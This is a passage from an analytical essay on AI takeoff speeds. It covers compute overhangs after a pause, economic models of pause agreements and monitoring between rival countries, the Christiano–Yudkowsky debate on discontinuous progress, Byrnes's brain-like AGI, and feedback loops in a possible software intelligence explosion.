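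Steven Byrnes answered with two thought experiments. In one, all the technical, economic and intellectual progress of the next century happens overnight. Extremely powerful AGI exists the next morning, so takeoff takes a day. In the other, everyone on Earth hibernates for 20 years and then carries on as before. AGI arrives 20 years later, but takeoff is just as fast.

Takeoff lasts from its start date to its end date, so its length changes only if one date moves further than the other. Hibernation delays both by 20 years, so takeoff takes just as long. The overnight century brings both forward, but the end more than the start, so takeoff is shorter. Speeding up every technology therefore doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, nor does slowing down every technology guarantee a fast one.

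Byrnes concluded that anyone who wants to slow takeoff by speeding something up has to say what the binding constraint is. Ideally, people would advance everything else and leave that constraint in place for as long as possible. Many who expect AGI to come from today's methods think the supply of chips is all or much of the constraint. On that view, making more chips is the worst way to try to slow takeoff.

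Zoellner conceded that he might have been "carried away" by the idea of an overhang in everything. He still thought a long-lasting cap on training runs would be dangerous. He also said that if he had $7 trillion to spend on AI, he would rather put half into research on controllable algorithms than all of it into chip factories.

Another participant, who worked on AI chips, defended the plan on different grounds. If companies stopped investing in AI for 20 years while computing became 256 times cheaper, $7 trillion worth of hardware would cost $27 billion, and the first successful developer could have a vast surplus of hardware available. But if companies put every new chip into an AI cluster as soon as they made it, developers would see problems as their systems grew. He also thought chips designed for large transformers might not be able to run a very different and more dangerous kind of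 AI.

Byrnes, who worries about a breakthrough that needs a different algorithm, agreed that he would prefer a world with few flexible chips, but he doubted that Altman's plan would produce one. He compared the plan to trying to reduce the number of red cars by building 100 factories for blue ones. The new factories could switch to red cars, and even if they didn't, they would free other factories to make more red cars.

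These objections don't refute the premise that surplus hardware can speed up takeoff, or the claim that using existing chips more fully reduces the surplus under current methods. But a later start means a larger surplus only if the supply of computing power keeps growing during the delay, and whether it would is also the main uncertainty about pauses.

### The speed of takeoff after a pause

AI Impacts found little evidence from other technologies that progress jumps back to its old trend after an outside event has held it back. A reader objected that AI may be different because its limiting input may be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper even if frontier development pauses. Most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so nothing accumulates while that research stops.

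The objection is at least partly right, because people also buy chips for phones, games and scientific work. But a pause would still remove some of the demand that pays for better chips, and the size of that loss matters even more over ten years than over the five considered earlier. Zoellner's example was a ten-year cap of 10^26 FLOP on training runs, about a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. By the end of the ten years, the compute available for a run would be about 54 times greater if only computing power per dollar kept improving, and about 9,500 times greater if compute grew as fast as AI chip sales do now.

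An economic model gives a rough idea of what this could do to takeoff. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan of Texas A&M University uses a scale of capability, F, that runs from 0 for an AI that automates software engineering to 1 for an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Capability rises at a rate of

φ(F) × √(research compute)

where φ(F) is how productive research is with AI of that capability. It rises tenfold between the two ends of the scale. Compute doubles every six months, so research at a fixed capability becomes twice as fast each year. Gan sets the model so that takeoff takes 18 months without a pause, a figure from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

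Suppose now that developers stop at F = 0 and later resume with the usual share of their compute. If the pause has made research r times faster at a given capability, Gan's equation implies that takeoff lasts

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/r) months

The table shows the results for three rates of growth in compute during the pause. In each case, compute returns to doubling every six months when the pause ends.

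| Length of pause | Compute doubles every six months | Compute grows 1.49 times a year | Compute does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 15.8 months | 18 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 13.9 months | 18 months |
| 5 years | 1.0 month | 8.9 months | 18 months |

A long pause can shorten takeoff from a year and a half to a few weeks if chip production continues unchecked, but not if the pause also stops the growth of compute. The column for six-month doubling is probably too pessimistic, because it implies fourfold growth a year. That is faster than chip sales are growing now, and AI companies would have less reason to buy chips during a pause.

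Even in that column, a one-year pause delays the end of takeoff by about five months, because people gain 12 months at the start and lose nearly seven during takeoff. That is close to the two-for-one trade that the commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post guessed.

Developers also do not have to resume at full speed. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so it can follow the original 18-month path with 12.5 per cent of its compute instead of 50 per cent and use the rest for safety research. A regulator could achieve something similar by raising a cap on training runs in steps rather than abolishing it, and the surplus compute would then be dangerous mainly if somebody broke the rules.

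### Agreements while compute keeps growing

*Agreements Have a Clock* is mainly about how long two rival countries could keep each other from breaking such rules. In its scenario, one country leads by six months, and both agree to stop improving AI while they continue safety research. If the follower cheats, it initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from adopting the leader's ideas and the rest from its own research. It gains less from the leader's ideas as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

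But compute keeps growing during the pause, so the follower's research would be faster if it cheated later. The time it needs to catch up falls to 8.6 months if it cheats one year into the agreement, and to 5.7 months if it cheats after two. This leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond.

Gan assigns illustrative values to the outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race, and a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unattractive, since a cheater who is caught ends up in the race. If the follower has w months before it catches up, inspectors must find cheating at a rate of at least

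0.383 / w discoveries a month

The less time the countries have, the more intensively they must monitor. In Gan's example, each country would pay for monitoring that yields at most 0.0556 discoveries a month, because a higher rate would cost more than the agreement is worth. The required rate reaches this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when w has fallen to 6.9 months, and after that the agreement is no longer worth its cost.

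Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, the limit is 25.5 months. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040.

These dates are much less certain than they look. Gan chose illustrative values for the outcomes and assumed that a cheating leader would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. Gan also treats the moment the follower overtakes the leader as decisive. But if the follower cheated from the start of a 36-month pause, it would overtake the leader only temporarily, and the leader would still reach the top of the scale first. The agreement would then be more stable than the 18.9-month figure suggests, unless a brief lead were valuable in itself.

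The direction of the effect seems more reliable. If the agreement also stopped compute from growing, the follower would need at least 12 months to catch up at any point in the pause, and monitoring would not have to intensify. Plan A already requires both sides to declare their compute and let inspectors count their chips, which would make limits on new chips easier to check. But such limits would also affect companies that want chips for ordinary services, so governments might find them harder to accept.

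### Safety work during the delay

A pause that also limits chips avoids a faster takeoff, but it makes AI safer only if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* deals with this part of the problem. Gan assumes that danger comes both from having a powerful AI in use and from training a stronger one, and that safety research reduces both:

monthly danger = (danger of current AI + danger of advancing it) × e^(−S)

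S is the stock of safety knowledge. Gan follows the AI Futures Project in setting the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent for a full-speed takeoff. He chooses the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause, with normal safety work and no growth in compute, reduces that chance to 40 per cent. The 40 per cent is therefore an assumption, but the same equation shows how much the chance of catastrophe depends on what happens during that year.

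| Safety learning during a one-year pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Half the normal rate, with all compute serving customers | 57% |
| Normal rate | 40% |
| 2.16 times the normal rate, with research compute moved to safety | 15% |

The pause slightly increases the risk if no learning happens during it, because people spend another year with an AI that is already somewhat dangerous. If a lot of compute shifts to safety, the same pause removes most of the risk. A tenfold increase in safety compute only about doubles the rate of learning, because Gan assumes that extra compute has diminishing returns.

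There may also be too little time for safety research. Gan considers a regulator who wants to keep the danger below about 5 per cent a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Safety research would have to make the final AI about 57 times less dangerous, which takes at least 17.2 months even if all compute goes to safety. The regulator has 30 months in total, so if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot meet both goals, however it divides the compute.

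The model leaves out much of what OpenAI hoped to gain from a slow takeoff. In Gan's equations, the danger of advancing AI depends on how much capability increases, not how quickly, so a sudden jump that leaves governments and companies no time to respond carries no extra penalty. Adding such a penalty would strengthen the case for limiting chip production during a pause. A pause without safety research would still not be useful, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of that research removes.

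## Whether weaker AI must come before AGI

A slow takeoff lets people learn from early mistakes only if weaker versions of AGI come first. On the stack view, companies build the stack piece by piece, but this doesn't guarantee weaker versions, because parts can accumulate without the result gradually improving. A bridge, for example, may take years to build, and no car can cross it until the last section is in place.

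*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 blog debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether weaker AI must come before AGI. Hanson expected AI to develop over decades, with each invention helping people to make the next. Yudkowsky suspected that general intelligence has a threshold. In a 2008 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he compared it to "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

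### Christiano and Drexler on gradual arrival

Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) has become the standard argument that AGI will arrive gradually. It argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the full version, so slightly worse AI will come before AGI. It adds that this AI would be almost as useful as AGI, so it would already have transformed the economy by the time AGI arrived.

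Christiano, as quoted by AI Impacts, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. World output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in history. Bostrom would call it moderate, since he reserves "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries.

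*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop smoothly and still fail this test. Suppose AI accounts for 1 per cent of world output, and AI output quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3 per cent. The first one-year doubling of total output begins after about 2.9 years, but no four-year doubling is complete until about 3.2 years. Christiano's definition counts this as a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at a constant rate. The definition therefore measures how early AI matters to the economy rather than how smoothly it improves. Christiano did not rule out a fast takeoff in this sense, and later put its probability at about 30 per cent.

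The engineer Eric Drexler reached a similar conclusion from a different argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He treats AI development as an industry in which people use tools to make better tools. Before anyone could build an AGI agent, meaning a single system that pursues goals in every field, they would need software that can design, train and test AI systems. Companies could use the same software to produce many AI services worth selling on their own, such as translation, engineering design and programming. By the time somebody could build the agent, these services would already do most of the tasks it could do.

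Drexler's argument is the closest of these to the stack view, because in it the weaker products come out of the stack itself. Later critics objected that he had missed foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then use for many tasks. Drexler expected a wide range of abilities to come from many specialised systems, whereas one language model can translate, write programs and summarise contracts. His main conclusion still holds, since foundation models are also useful products that came before AGI. But his reason for it is weaker, because developers don't have to add abilities one service at a time if a single training run can produce many together.

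### How often technologies jump

Christiano's first step relies on a general pattern in technology, which researchers can check against history. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, if a record stands at 600 units, usually rises by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 after five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

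AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large, in 20 of the 38 trends it studied. Many of these came from trends too irregular to extrapolate with confidence. Only 14 of the large jumps clearly broke an established trend. Ten events produced all 14, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent).

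That percentage overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, clear jump in any one year, or about 2 per cent over 20 years. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that perhaps a third of the 12, or 8 per cent of all 50, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

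The type of measurement seems to matter a great deal:

| What the trend measures | Trends | Trends with a jump of 10 years or more | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical quantity, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
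| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Jumps were common in single features and rare in measures close to what people wanted from the product. Christiano would expect this, since he thinks progress is smoothest in whatever developers are trying to improve. But six trends is a small sample, and the counts depend on how researchers extend a trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that fits the earlier data better.

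The sample includes two AI trends, and neither contains a jump of even ten years. One is the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018, and the other is the error rate in an image-recognition contest that AlexNet, a neural network, won in 2012. The contest trend is weaker evidence because there were only two earlier years to compare with.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews reasons why AGI might be an exception to gradual progress and finds none of them convincing, though it calls the question open. One is that developers could copy an AGI onto huge numbers of machines as soon as it existed. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of all software, and that copying can make an existing jump bigger but does not create one. A new audio player, for example, doesn't cause a jump, because it replaces a slightly worse one that was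 already on every computer.

### Steady improvement and sudden results

Some of the ten events came from technologies that had been improving steadily. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, cites the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but this did not affect the speed record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two British airmen did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, and the record jumped by more than a century of progress.

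The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, did the same for weapons. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it cannot cross the Atlantic unless it reaches about 7,000 knots. Grace notes that anyone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump. But they would also have needed to know the threshold. Engineers could calculate this speed from the distance, but nobody has a formula for the ability or computing power at which AI becomes AGI.

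Yudkowsky raises a similar objection in his comments on Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that every breakthrough has precursors, but thinks they may be useless or come too late to matter. Only about an hour before physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942, their pile of uranium and graphite was almost able to sustain one. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these were not slightly slower versions of their working aircraft.

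Yudkowsky mainly disputes Christiano's second step. He argues that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have much less than 95 per cent of AGI's ability, and that even an AI with 95 per cent of the ability may have very little of the effect. He says researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and regulation takes up most of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination. He expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI could get around such obstacles, and a sudden catastrophe to follow.

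Yudkowsky also appeals to human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have built nothing like a nuclear reactor, so a fairly small change seems to have produced an enormous difference in ability. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, and that if chimpanzees had been bred for useful work, there might have been many useful species between them and us. Yudkowsky answers that the small genetic change still shows what kinds of mind are possible, and that AI researchers could come across a similar change before their weaker systems have had much effect. Both points seem right. Evolution shows that such a jump can happen, but it is poor evidence of how likely a jump is when thousands of engineers are looking for every useful step on the way.

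### AlphaGo

The board game Go is a difficult example for anyone who expects gradual progress. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Many specialists had thought such a win was about ten years away.

As Yudkowsky points out, AlphaGo broke the trend in how well computers played Go while adding little to existing AI technology. Almost everything in it was already public. Researchers had used neural networks to recognise images since 1989, and programs had learned board games by playing against themselves since the 1950s. AlphaGo's method for searching through possible moves dated from 2006.

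DeepMind's tests show that weaker versions of AlphaGo were possible. On the scale its researchers used, the best earlier commercial program was rated about 1,900. AlphaGo was rated about 2,900 on a single machine and about 2,400 without the network that judged who was winning, so even the incomplete program was far ahead of its rivals. Facebook was developing a similar Go program at the time, which played like a strong amateur.

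Weaker versions of DeepMind's Go program existed, but most were used only briefly and inside the company, so the public saw a jump. One explanation is that DeepMind put far more engineering into Go than any earlier project had, so it could make several advances before anyone else made one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two usual causes of jumps, a lack of earlier effort and a technology that cannot work at all until every part is in place. It puts early aircraft mainly in the first group and nuclear weapons in the second.

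Few people would have paid much for a slightly better Go program in 2014. Many companies now compete to sell slightly better AI, so a low-effort jump like AlphaGo's looks less likely for AGI. This argument does not apply to methods that the large laboratories neglect.

### Byrnes and the undiscovered core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes thinks AGI will come from such a neglected method. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that large language models will never become AGI, however much developers enlarge or refine them, and that a different kind of algorithm will. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million similar units. He regards it as a single general learning algorithm. Its instructions fit into a fairly small genome, and it has let people invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to its design.

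Byrnes expects this algorithm to need very little hardware. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could both train and run an AGI that thinks as well and as fast as a person. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so this would be about 2×10^22. Ten H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak could do that in two months, and he thinks a couple of weeks is more likely. Colossus 2 has enough chips to perform the same number of operations in about half a minute.

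Byrnes's most important claim about gradual arrival is that the new method could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligence with 0 to 30 person-years of research. He says the AI 2027 scenario has millions of person-years between the same two points. He expects the transition to take at most two years, and possibly no time at all if a single training run takes the system past both points. These estimates don't depend on AI improving itself, which would only shorten the last part of the transition.

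Byrnes argues that brain-like AI would skip the stage of being useful but weaker than AGI because of how it learns. A language model imitates human text, so it picks up a lot of human knowledge early and is useful long before it is AGI. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language with its own grammar. Until it could use language and reason well, it would look worse than existing language models. Byrnes expects that any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from being useful, so the hard problems would already be solved by the time it impressed anyone.

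Byrnes adds that a gradual takeoff needs something that slows progress after the method can do impressive things but before it reaches superintelligence. That obstacle would have to last through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what it would be. If researchers did get stuck, he thinks they could look for missing tricks in some 100,000 existing papers on the brain.

Byrnes concedes that people rarely leave a very profitable invention undiscovered for years after it becomes possible. He lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also compares the algorithm for AGI to a mathematical proof that is short and elegant but takes decades to find. In 2025, he expected AGI in 5 to 25 years.

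If Byrnes is right, the small-stack reading is correct and the missing input is an idea. But the brain proves only that an efficient algorithm exists. The sudden jump also depends on that algorithm having no useful weaker versions, which the brain does not show.

### Whether a new method would have weak versions

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes this part, arguing that researchers are unlikely to find the most efficient form of the algorithm first. They might start with one that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and run it on a large cluster. The commenter therefore expects somebody to automate much of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. This could happen even if the algorithm has a simple core. Thirty pages might be enough to describe the core of a modern language model, but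 it took years of research to develop.

The same commenter uses Go to estimate how long AI might take to cross the range of human ability. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best. Progress across different training runs was slower. The commenter estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

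How long a 30- to 300-fold increase in training compute takes depends on how much compute the new method's first useful version uses. If that version already needs all of the largest data centres, and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the increase takes about two to three and a half years. But if it needs only ten H100s, a 300-fold increase requires 3,000, or 0.2 per cent of Colossus 2's compute, which the developer could rent immediately. The two sides therefore disagree most sharply over how inefficient the first useful version would be.

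The second reply is that developers would combine the new method with existing ones. They could train a brain-like system on the same enormous collections of text as a language model, which would make it useful earlier and smooth its progress. Byrnes doubts this, because a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to repeat it. He thinks a habit of repeating would hold back a system meant to work things out, and that the combined system would be no better than a language model. The commenter answers that people do learn by imitation, and might learn more if they could read as much as a language model does. Nobody has built such a system, so neither side can cite an experiment.

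Another participant argues that because natural selection keeps only changes that help straight away, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts, each useful when it appeared. If there are 20 parts, researchers might have a weak AGI after finding a few and still need years to find the rest. A third participant points out that copying differs from evolving. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

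On balance, the replies make a jump from irrelevance to superintelligence in 30 person-years look unlikely. Most new methods begin in an inefficient form, and companies have strong reasons to use anything that improves their existing models. The argument is weakest if researchers can develop the method on a few machines, because they could then remove most of the inefficiency before trying it at scale, as Byrnes expects them to.

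### New paradigms in the 2026 debate

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI is not necessarily far away even if language models cannot become AGI. People who think they cannot often conclude that it is. Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted n years will last another n. More exactly, the chance that it lasts at least t more years is n/(n + t).

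Transformers appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25 per cent chance of another advance on that scale within about five years. The rule is crude, and an equally important new method might not produce AGI. But it shows that AGI could require a new paradigm and still arrive in the early 2030s.

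Alexander also expects the new paradigm to arrive without a jump in capability. Laboratories have little reason to switch while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stopped, they would try the alternatives they already knew about, and one of these would probably start where language models had left off and improve at about the same rate.

Another of his points counts against this. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to build up to larger models. He thinks a new method could skip this stage, because the chips for brain-sized models already exist. That would be a late-method overhang. If a new method received in months the growth in compute that transformers received over years, it could easily improve faster than they did.

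Researchers still dispute whether AGI needs a new paradigm. Many people take how little practice humans need as evidence that AI is missing an algorithm. A teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, while self-driving cars need vastly more training data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) challenges this comparison on the grounds that the teenager has already spent almost two decades learning about the world. A critic there accepts that the comparison is unfair, but replies that current methods have still not produced AGI.

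Byrnes returned to the subject in July 2026 with *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (reinforcement learning). One reader took from it that a model learns something from every token it imitates, but needs orders of magnitude more tokens to learn something new from rewards. If Byrnes is right, language models may improve more slowly once they have absorbed what people know. He loses his main reason for expecting a different method to be necessary if reinforcement learning can take them well past that point.

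### What language models have shown so far

From 2018 to 2023, language models progressed much as Christiano would have expected. Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from scaling up the main stage of training a millionfold, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Developers mostly scaled up the same method, so each model had a weaker predecessor of the same kind. When this kind of scaling slowed, they trained the existing models further with reinforcement learning rather than starting again, which is how Byrnes's critics expect a new method to be introduced.

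Investors, at least, also think the weaker systems have been valuable. The largest technology companies have more than tripled their capital spending since 2024, and much of it pays for AI that falls short of AGI. It is harder now than in 2021 to argue that such systems will have little effect before the final breakthrough.

Other parts of the record fit Yudkowsky better. A millionfold increase over three generations is about 100-fold per generation, so the public saw a few large steps rather than gradual improvement. Use of the models also rose much more abruptly than the technology improved. ChatGPT added training on human feedback and a simple chat window to a type of model that OpenAI had been selling for two years, and it reached tens of millions of people within months. World output is also nowhere near doubling in four years. This does not refute Christiano, who set no date for that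 doubling, but the growth figures so far are consistent with both his prediction and Yudkowsky's.

None of this tests Byrnes's theory directly, because he also expects language models to improve gradually. It would count against his theory if a language model could do something he says none ever will, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. The models have kept improving since he wrote, which makes his prediction riskier, but he stood by his overall view in 2026.

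If AGI comes from language models or from something developers add to them, weaker versions will almost certainly come first, because they are already on sale. If it comes from a separate line of research, the success of language models may make its arrival look more sudden. An early version of the new method would have to outperform very capable products before customers or investors paid attention, and each new language model raises that standard.

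## How the stack limits the speed of AI-driven AI progress

AI systems short of AGI already do part of the work of building their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures showing that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026. By August, AI was completing 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March.

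Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years. They estimate that one developer's current compute could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. If these AIs built better AIs, and those did better research, progress that would have taken years might take months. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Its speed depends on whether the AIs need more from the stack than existing chips.

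Tom Davidson built an early formal model of the process in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He used a version of the substitution model in which effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more of the work. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and his central estimate was about three years.

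*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) describes the 2023 model as covering hardware research, spending on compute and partial automation. The paper's own model focuses on software, because software might improve quickly even if nobody built more chips.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, better training data and better ways to use a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so existing factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, and also mine and transport the materials.

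| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold |

Davidson and his co-authors call these percentages very rough, and assume that AI has taken over all the work in that loop and that regulation or conflict does not interfere. They expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can observe their own researchers doing it. They expect chip production to come last, because it needs advanced robots.

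The last column shows how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. For software, the authors suppose that the first AI as able as a top human expert takes 10^29 FLOP to train, about 200 times as much as Grok 4. A person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP, so matching human efficiency would be a 100,000-fold improvement. They guess that software could improve another ten-millionfold beyond that.

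They expect a hundredfold improvement in chips from the current kind of technology. The rest of the millionfold improvement would come from approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit of information. The energy available on Earth limits chip production. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would allow a further billionfold increase.

The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories, but twice as many software researchers may not find twice as many improvements. The loops can also reinforce each other. The paper puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and at 90 per cent for all three loops.

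They describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible:

- *Gradual.* Better software and chip designs are not enough for acceleration. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as robots build more factories.
- *Bumpy.* Software improves effective compute about a thousandfold in a rapid burst, then slows down until the hardware loops catch up.
- *Rapid.* Software improves effective compute at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI finds ways to make chips and build factories faster, so there is no noticeable slowdown.

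In the gradual and bumpy scenarios, AI becomes far more capable than people only after a long industrial expansion, much as the stack view predicts. That expansion would involve many countries, whereas the owners of existing chips and algorithms would control a software-only takeoff.

### When a loop accelerates

Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so a feedback loop accelerates only if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. If r is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of input, r must be greater than 1.

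For software, where output means the efficiency of the algorithms, Forethought uses Davidson and Houlden's estimate that r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, each doubling of research inputs has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The figure would be lower for research labour alone and would fall as chips approached physical limits.

The range for software covers completely different futures. Suppose AIs do all the research, and twice the software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AIs. In a simple model, each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

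2^(1/r) / 2

The table shows how long a 1,000-fold improvement, or about ten doublings, would take if the first doubling took three months.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one | Time for a 1,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 4,500 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 8 months |

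The central estimate of r, 1.2, gives only mild acceleration at first. With an r of 3.6, the tenth doubling would take about a day, but developers need three months to train a new model. To keep up, they would have to train much faster or improve existing models without retraining them, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

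### Whether fixed compute stops the software loop

These estimates of r treat research labour as the only input, but researchers also need compute for experiments. According to a forum summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), compute accounts for about two-thirds of the research input, and holding compute fixed cuts the returns to labour about threefold, to below 1.

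Whether fixed compute stops the loop depends on how well labour can replace it. Economists often describe this with the formula

Y = (aK^p + (1 − a)L^p)^(1/p)

Here, Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour, and a is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a = 0.5 and K = L = 1, so Y = 1, and labour then grows while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity is below 1, p is negative, so L^p shrinks towards zero as L grows. Eventually only the compute term matters, and Y approaches 0.5^(1/p). At an elasticity of 0.5, p is −1 and research can become at most 2 times as fast. At 0.8, p is −0.25 and the maximum is 16 times.

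| Elasticity | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |

The maximum also depends on a, the weight given to compute. Raising a from a half to two-thirds lowers the maximum from 2 to 1.5 when the elasticity is 0.5, and from 16 to about 5 when it is 0.8.

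Epoch AI has used an elasticity of 0.7, estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon fizzle out. Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee rather than the typical one.

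Davidson also argues that the real input to AI research is experiments, not compute. Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, and better researchers can learn more from small experiments or stop unpromising ones early. A car or washing-machine factory has no real equivalent to these gains. Finally, AI companies have several ways to make progress, and they can choose whichever needs the least extra compute.

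His best guess is that p lies between −0.2 and 0, an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He says values in this range make little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But his own formula implies that 1,000 times the labour makes progress about 32 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and only about 10 times as fast at 0.83. A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, so his larger point holds, but compute would begin to matter earlier than he suggests.

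Davidson estimates a 10–40 per cent chance of a large software explosion, which he defines as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

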